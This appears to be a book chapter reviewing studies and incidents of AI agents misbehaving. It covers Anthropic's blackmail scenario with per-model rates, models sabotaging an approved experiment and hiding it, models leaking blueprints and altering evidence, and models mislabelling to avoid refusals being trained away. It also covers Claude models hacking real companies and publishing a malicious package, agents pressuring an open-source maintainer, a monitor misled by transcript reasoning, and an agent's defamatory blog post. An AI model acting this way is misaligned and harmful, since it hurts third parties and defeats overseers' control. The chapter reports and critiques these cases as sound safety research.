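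Each character started as a paragraph describing its occupation and relationships with other characters. Software around the model kept a written record of the character's experiences. When the character had to act, the software picked out recent, important and relevant memories and added them to the model's input. The model also drew general conclusions from the memories and wrote plans for the day, and the software added both to the record.

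The characters turned off the stove when breakfast was burning. The game represented Smallville as a tree, with the whole town at the root, houses and shops on the branches, and single objects at the tips. The stove was an entry in this tree with a state, such as "on". When the model's input included the burning breakfast, the model wrote that the character turned off the stove. The game's software then changed the stove's entry to match, and any character who looked at the stove afterwards found it off.

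The sentence has no effect outside the game because no program there acts on it. Park and colleagues mention that such characters might one day run social robots. A robot in a real kitchen could respond to the same sentence by turning a real knob.

Conversations also stayed inside the game. The researchers told one character that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the characters passed on invitations, asked each other out and arrived together at the right time. Each invitation became an entry in another character's record.

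People could still watch the characters and talk to them, so Smallville had one channel to the outside. Park and colleagues warned that users might form one-sided attachments to characters, and recommended keeping logs to reduce the risk of deepfakes and tailored persuasion.

### An email agent at an invented company

The characters in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had much more harmful options. The study cast language models as "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without anyone's approval.

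In the main version, the system prompt, the standing instruction an operator places at the start of a model's input, gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The emails then showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace Alex that afternoon with a system with the same outlook. They also showed that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

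The prompt contained no instruction to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers had removed most of the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change his mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

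Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. A further version removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement. Another Claude model read the transcripts, with help from simple text matching, to count the blackmail attempts. These are the rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
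| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. With both restored, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

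In a less realistic version, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Anthropic left out models that had cancelled the call even without a motive, and reports that seven of the remaining ten cancelled it in more than half their runs.

Nobody was hurt, because Kyle was fictional and the messages reached no one. In the runs that produced these figures, the model had no email program. It received the inbox as structured text and wrote its blackmail email as part of its reply. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer, reading screenshots and moving a virtual mouse to click Send. The email system on that computer was simulated, which protected outsiders, as GQ's imitation mail server did.

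This protection holds only if the surroundings are actually simulated. Claude models later attacked real companies during an exercise whose instructions wrongly described the network as simulated.

### Runs in which the model called the situation real

Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4 would behave differently if it recognized a test, as some malware does in a virtual machine. The researchers added a notice to the prompt that the model was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting.

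The model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was an evaluation in 64.8 per cent of 500 runs and that it was real in 21.4 per cent. In the rest, it did not say which. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it had called an evaluation (about 21 of 324) and 55.1 per cent of those it had called real (about 59 of 107).

Most of the blackmail occurred in runs that the model did not call an evaluation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had blackmailed Kyle because it thought the scenario was a game. Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in less artificial situations, but cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output.

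The comparison is also weak because the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote instead of assigning them at random. Whatever led the model to write that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely. Once that statement is in the text, the model's later predictions depend on it. A thriller whose hero decides the danger is real continues differently from one whose hero discovers a hoax. The figures are therefore evidence against the model playing a game it took to be harmless, but they are compatible with it continuing a story.

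### Whether the model was only continuing a story

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) offered a reason to expect such stories. The essay mainly argues that developers left the assistant character largely undefined, and that models fill the gap partly with what people have written about language models. One reply in the discussion summed up the essay's worry that people are placing themselves in a story that ends with the AI turning against humanity. An AI that discovers an executive's secret shortly before he shuts it down fits easily into that story.

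Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize the experiments on scientific grounds. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues argue that, similarly, a scenario that pushes a model towards blackmail shows that the model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting.

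They also argue that the cover story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver after reading that another is better, and nobody would call that dangerous. If the conflict is about shutting the model down, the same wavering looks like a fight for survival. They add that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not predict what he will do offstage. They do not rule out that AI systems could scheme, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

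This is a convincing objection to reading 96 per cent as a forecast. Anthropic said that it knew of no such case in real use, and that its prompts put the important facts so close together that models may have been more likely to use all of them, a Chekhov's gun effect. The purpose of the exercise may also have favoured drama. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team telling the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people".

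A year after the experiment, Anthropic's researchers largely accepted the story explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the underlying problem was Claude 4's safety training, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In their view, when the model was given an inbox and the ability to act, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs.

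They support this with two findings. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models also misbehaved less after they were trained on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

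Even if the story explanation is right, the behaviour can still matter, because a model that tends to continue a dramatic inbox in a dramatic way has that tendency in any job where it reads email. Real inboxes also contain affairs, dismissals and threats. An outsider can also write the story on purpose. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, a message that claimed to come from a rival company asked for confidential blueprints. The models had no evidence that the message was genuine, yet all 16 leaked the blueprints in at least some runs.

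The comparison with an actor has a similar limit. An actor who notices that someone has swapped the prop knife for a real one will stop the scene. The closest available test of whether a model would also stop is the set of runs that Claude Opus 4 described as real, and it blackmailed Kyle more often in those runs.

### Results for newer models

*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter announcement of the same research from May 2026, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the original scenario.

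That result calls for caution. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. They now prefer training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma. These conversations resemble the test much less, and training on them worked as well with far less data.

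The other reason is that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being in an evaluation raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. That is still far below the rate for Claude Opus 4.

Lynch and colleagues also put six developers' 2026 models into new simulated workplaces, with 20 runs of each scenario per model. A separate AI agent ran each scenario and played the human colleagues, so the characters' emails and messages went to another language model.

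In one scenario, each model worked at an AI company and had objected to an experiment before its managers approved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once. The other ten models never did, though most of them sometimes intervened openly.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are small, but the two rates are much closer than those Anthropic found for Claude Opus 4.

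In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked the model to tidy up records that exposed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Stories about rebellious machines explain this result less well, because the models that altered the records were doing what their user had asked.

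Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they did not find a situation where the model fails.

### The same output with a real mail server

These experiments are poor evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, which is a matter of its dispositions. They provide much better evidence of what would follow if it did.

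Suppose a company connects Claude Opus 4 to its real mail server, and the model sends a real executive who is having an affair the same email it wrote to Kyle. The executive then receives a real threat, just as the user in Mara's story lost a real ledger. The story explanation may make such an email less likely, but an email that did arrive would be no less harmful.

A blackmail rate of 96 per cent hurts nobody when the mail server is simulated. But if a million offices used an agent with real email, and it blackmailed one person per 100,000 offices, ten people would receive threats (the number of offices and the second rate are invented).

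The output can also be a judgement about another AI. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript that AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time when told that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to train such refusals away, and 3.3 per cent of the time when told that "compliant" labels would have that effect. The training was fictional, but AI companies do use models' judgements in real training, where the same wrong label could change how a later model behaves.

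In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of the researchers behind the 2025 experiment on why nobody had seen such blackmail in practice. The researcher said the agents then in use could read email but not send it, needed a person's approval to act, and ran in sandboxes. By the summer of 2026, according to Lynch and colleagues, developers were giving agents more tools and more permission to make decisions without human input.

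## Claude models that attacked real companies in an exercise they were told was simulated

The blackmail emails in Anthropic's 2025 experiment reached nobody because the mail system was simulated. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

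Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organization. Claude had attacked the same company in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

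The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic had not noticed any of them until it searched. By the time it published, it had contacted two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### The exercise and its open connection

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system to find hidden data called the flag. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, built the environments. Each had its own fictional scenario, and in one Claude played an employee attacking their own company's internal systems. Developers run such exercises to learn what a model could do for a criminal, so Anthropic had left out the filters that block attacks in its public products. The models still had their ordinary safety training.

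The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it until the July review. It concedes that someone should have checked every route to the internet before the exercises began, and that monitoring the logs would have revealed the problem sooner.

The scenarios were fictional, but the models' tool calls ran real commands. Commands aimed at the invented company's server acted on a practice machine, but those aimed at any other address went over the internet to the machine there, whoever owned it. A gateway that denied traffic by default, like GQ's, would have stopped those outgoing commands regardless of what the models had been told.

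Anthropic had told the models they were offline, and practice networks often include realistic details, so a model had some reason to think a convincing website was part of the exercise. That reason was stronger in some incidents than in others. Anthropic examined this in a much longer assessment in September, partly by replaying the transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with a familiar name

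Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of an invented company's chat application. It took more than 1,800 actions against the practice system without finding the user's name. It then searched more widely and found a real company whose name was almost the same as the invented one's and whose application was on the public internet.

In all four runs of this exercise, the model broke into the real company's systems. Across the runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considered this the most serious damage of the three incidents. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the model also deleted a user's account and read users' chat histories, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

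In every run, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, and it carried on. When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked whether this was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time. But when asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time, usually because it assumed that the organizers had an arrangement with the company. If the researchers then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none.

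The replays support the view that the model's mistake was about permission. When the transcript was unaltered, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (67 per cent). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

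An AI agent can accept that its target is real and still treat an attack on it as part of an exercise. An exercise with real targets is less strange than it sounds, because human security testers also attack real systems, with the owner's consent. But human testers are expected to have that consent before they start, and in replays of the key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of runs.

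### The package that ran on 15 real systems

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, did write that its surroundings were simulated. A document in its exercise described a Python package that employees of an invented company would install from PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, and the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it.

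The model spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package it eventually published was publicly available for just under an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, the package ran on 15 real computers.

Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to see whether they are malicious. GQ's analysts did similar work.

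At one of these companies, the package obtained the scanner's credentials and sent them to a collection point the model had set up. The model then used the credentials to get into the company's live database. The model did not know the company existed when it published the package. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though its purpose was to find unsafe ones.

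Unlike GQ's physical PCs, this scanner held valuable working credentials and did not block them from being sent out. The package was harmful even though it ran in a sandbox and the model had written it as part of a fictional scenario.

### How Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was simulated

Early in the run, Mythos 5 suspected, correctly, that it was on the real internet. It wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about the registry's defences against automated sign-ups, and reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and would not be acceptable. But it did not recognize the genuine authorities that had certified the sites' connections, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. It concluded that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. When the security companies' scanners installed its package,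 it took them for scripted actors.

Anthropic tested whether the evidence had been unclear by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the earlier text. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore usually interpret the evidence correctly without hundreds of pages of its own attack in its context.

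The model's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88 per cent of its answers to a follow-up question. By the time it published, more than 1,300 actions later, it almost never did, perhaps because a character that has repeatedly called the world a simulation is likely to do so again.

The researchers then edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to its plan. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead with the attack in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated.

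Only an unambiguous statement reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route. The model never did so when a line in the latest output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing in the text, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

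Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the output of these tools contained signs that the model represented its surroundings as real. Such output can include made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

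### The research model that stopped

The third incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had found the flag. The model looked for the missing machine, reached the public internet, and spent a long time testing whether it was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet.

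Assuming the exercise was simulated, as it had been told, a Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and mistook nearby machines for other competitors' practice targets. It broke into one company's application. It later recognized a real company's name, declared the system out of bounds and stopped the attack without being told to.

In July Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, but said that three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend, though they were consistent with newer models behaving better. In September it published replays that started from the point where the model had recognized the company. The model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them. The original outcome therefore seems to have been lucky, although the model might have stopped later in some of the other replays.

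This model's behaviour did depend heavily on whether it wrote that its target was real. It stopped in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

It also gave up readily when it was allowed to. The original exercise gave it an impossible task and no option to stop. The researchers added an instruction that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, then replayed the exercise from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. In these replays, it always abandoned the task within four turns.

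### Operational failure or alignment failure

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A model is aligned, roughly, if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Anthropic argued that the models had pursued only the task it gave them, that it had described their environment wrongly, and that it was "arguably" reasonable for them to mistake the real systems for simulations.

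The same report contains evidence against that judgement. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and attacked it anyway. Anthropic also admitted that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package "fall[s] short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed about its surroundings. A human player who had to look for money to register an account would probably have suspected that he had left the exercise.

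thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, insists that the important failure was one of alignment, with failures of infrastructure and monitoring besides. In his view, an AI fails the test when it tries to attack something it should know is real, whether or not the attack succeeds. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary from Sophos, sees the same problem as in OpenAI's case, which he had called more of a containment story than an attacker story.

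Others doubted that the disclosure was entirely serious. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mocked it as a boast, and argues that the attacks would not have happened without prompting. The point about prompting is fair, since the models had been told to break into something and Anthropic itself thinks such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The suspicion that the disclosure was marketing is harder to defend, because Anthropic's later reports were considerably harsher on its models than the first.

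On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning (a tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task). Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, saying it should not have made such a strong claim based on what they wrote.

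This revision is convincing, but it is compatible with McKerchar's view. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended. Even if Mythos 5 had reasoned just as badly in a sealed network, the 15 scanners would never have received its package. The alignment findings matter for what such a model might do when it is online.

### A fourth incident, and what came of the review

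In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular had built this exercise too.

The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognized that it could no longer finish and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organization's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

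This version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and in about 1 per cent it considered that they might belong to someone else. Anthropic is less worried by this case than by the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop, although this did not help the organization whose machine it entered.

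Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The total was seven runs, a tiny fraction of those reviewed. But most of the reviewed runs never put a model in a comparable position, so we can't use the count to estimate how often a model would attack outsiders if its task were impossible and it had internet access.

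METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the investigation will initially last eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. An outside investigation is valuable because Anthropic conducted all the replays described above itself, and another AI model graded most of them.

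### Runs in which the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines and had to find protected data on a simulated network. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were off.

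UK AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Many of the 19 were connected steps in one agent's long effort, so there were fewer than 19 independent decisions to attack.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

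UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. Their investigation found no real-world harm. They add that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

No agent escaped its virtual machine or attacked UK AISI's own systems. The virtual machines protected the laboratory, but UK AISI had nothing like GQ's gateway to stop an agent from reaching third parties' systems.

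Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agents to think there was no solution within the rules. This probably encouraged them to look for one outside the rules, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs went outside the rules despite having the instructions they needed. UK AISI could not determine when the agents believed they were being tested.

### Whether telling the model the truth would have helped

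Two investigations of the UK AISI incident appeared on 23 October. In one, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise in a simulation so that no real maintainer was at risk. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

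The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one of these experiments. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The rate of attacks did not fall. Whenever the model argued invalidly, it concluded that the target was not real.

This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a blunt statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Where the correction appeared may explain the difference, though the exercises also differed in other ways. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, and its own tests showed that a reminder became much less effective after a few turns. It may be easier for the model to find reasons to disregard a line in a summary of past events.

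The second investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also replayed the original transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83 per cent of replays from one point, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The attack therefore depended partly on which model was in that position.

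Newer Claude models also do better in Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true in this test, which makes it difficult to study how the models act when they wrongly believe an environment is simulated.

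Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. The July incidents support this recommendation. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was connected to the real internet, so such a statement gives little assurance that a model's output will stay inside a simulation.

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was not real. In one, it used a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. The website was a mock-up, so the purchase hurt nobody, but the same reasoning would do harm on a real website. Anthropic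 did not find a definite root cause, and the behaviour became less common as training went on.

The claim that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards. When the company ran an existing monitor, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the reasoning in the transcript. When the company removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

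Both organizations have since restricted network access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes with no internet access and to check whether a task is impossible. Anthropic is also blocking outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters. UK AISI no longer gives agents in its cyber exercises open internet access by default. The principle behind these changes, stated in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), is that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

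## An agent with a written persona that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Shambaugh had just rejected the agent's code. Unlike the Claude models in the security exercises, this agent did not break into any systems, and nothing in the published record suggests that it thought it was in a simulation.

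### The rejected code

Matplotlib's maintainers work on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss software. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had received a surge of poor AI-generated pull requests, so the maintainers had begun to require that every new contribution involve a person who understood the change.

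Shambaugh had found a way to make one small operation faster. He measured the gain, described the solution and left the work as a first task for newcomers. He says this took him longer than making the change himself would have. On 10 February the agent opened a pull request with that change. Shambaugh closed it, saying the task was for human contributors.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It published the post on its own website and linked to it from the closed pull request. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

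The agent described all this in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed writing a "scathing blog post" and making it "a permanent public record". One lesson it drew was that "Research is weaponizable".

The agent correctly complained that Shambaugh had closed the pull request without reviewing the code. It also called him a hypocrite for getting his own 25 per cent speed-up accepted while rejecting "my 36% speedup". But according to the text of the pull request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the 36 per cent figure came from the benchmarks in the task description, which were Shambaugh's own. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

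The agent published an apology soon afterwards, but The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that it kept submitting code to other projects.

### From the persona file to a public page

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a harness that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model of their choice. OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in text files. *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026) describes one file that stores the agent's name, picture and tone of voice, and whether it identifies as an AI. Another, called SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values. The agent can edit these files.

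Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw inserts the persona files into the system prompt every time the agent takes a turn, so the model receives a description of who it is along with any news of what has happened. OpenClaw also runs the agent at intervals, so it can act when nobody has written to it.

MJ Rathbun's persona file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction "Don't stand down". It also encouraged the agent to have strong opinions and to try to work things out before asking for help. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and the section headed "The Only Real Rule" began with an instruction not to be an asshole.

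Shambaugh, who published the file after the operator shared it, was struck by how unremarkable it was. He found no sign of a jailbreak, the kind of prompt people often use to get around a model's safety training. The file was a plain-English description of who the agent was and what it believed.

The model's input included the persona and the news that Shambaugh had closed the request. The model used ordinary tool calls to search GitHub for his work, wrote the post, and then used more tool calls to upload it and add the comment linking to it. According to the operator, no person read the post before it went online.

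In an anonymous statement, the operator said he had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work, and set its own reminders to check for replies. When the agent told him about a comment, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The same character produced the agent's code and its blog post, but only the code needed a maintainer's approval. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares open-source projects' policies on AI, found that matplotlib was the only project that explicitly banned agents from dealing with it directly, and the only one that enforced its policy against this agent. The policy kept the code out of the library, but the maintainers had no control over the agent's website.

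To keep the agent from leaking his personal data, the operator ran it in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent was meant to publish on the open web. If the harness had saved each post as a draft for the operator to approve, the model could have written the same accusations without anyone else seeing them.

### How far the operator directed the post

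The operator says that he neither told the agent to attack Shambaugh nor read the post in advance. He says that after the agent reported the angry reaction, he told it only that it "should act more professional". He called the project a social experiment. Nobody has been able to check his account, and he did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

In Shambaugh's personal judgement, there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI or generated it by prompting a model in an ordinary chat.

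His main evidence for the first possibility is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that period. The research and the long posts also appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. This makes it very likely that software did the work, but it is much weaker evidence about whose idea the post was, because the operator could have suggested it in one short message.

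The agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which we would not expect if the operator had wanted to provoke people. But an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it, and there is no public record of his messages. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading widely, so at least one person had a reason to want the story to get attention. Shambaugh suspects that opportunists with no connection to the operator created it.

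A human could plausibly have been posing as the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* says that people passed off a great deal of their own activity as the work of AI on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54 per cent of activity there came from people posing as bots.

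*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects real-world cases of AI misbehaviour, describes the agent as writing and publishing the post autonomously. But the study identified the case from six online posts about the event, so it adds no independent evidence that the agent acted autonomously.

It is also unclear who wrote the persona. SOUL.md contained a line inviting the agent to update the file as it learned who it was, and the operator says he does not know when "Don't stand down" first appeared. Shambaugh thinks a person probably wrote the line about a programming god, which contains a spelling mistake, while other lines read like a model's work. He thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines, the agent added others, and nobody ordered the attack.

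### The person named in the post

Shambaugh was no better off because the agent was playing a part. When a novelist invents a bitter programmer who slanders an invented colleague, readers know that neither exists. The model's instructions also described a character, but the post on its website accused a real man by name. The post identified its author as an AI agent, but that gave readers no indication that any of the accusations were false.

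Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its blog without his account or the full GitHub discussion. His estimate is informal, and some of those commenters may simply have disagreed with matplotlib's policy. But it suggests that the post could persuade people who had no other information.

Shambaugh also worried that an AI system used to screen job applicants might later find the post and report that he was prejudiced. A similar problem soon arose in the press, when the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included quotations he had never written. A reporter had used an AI tool that made them up, and the site retracted the article.

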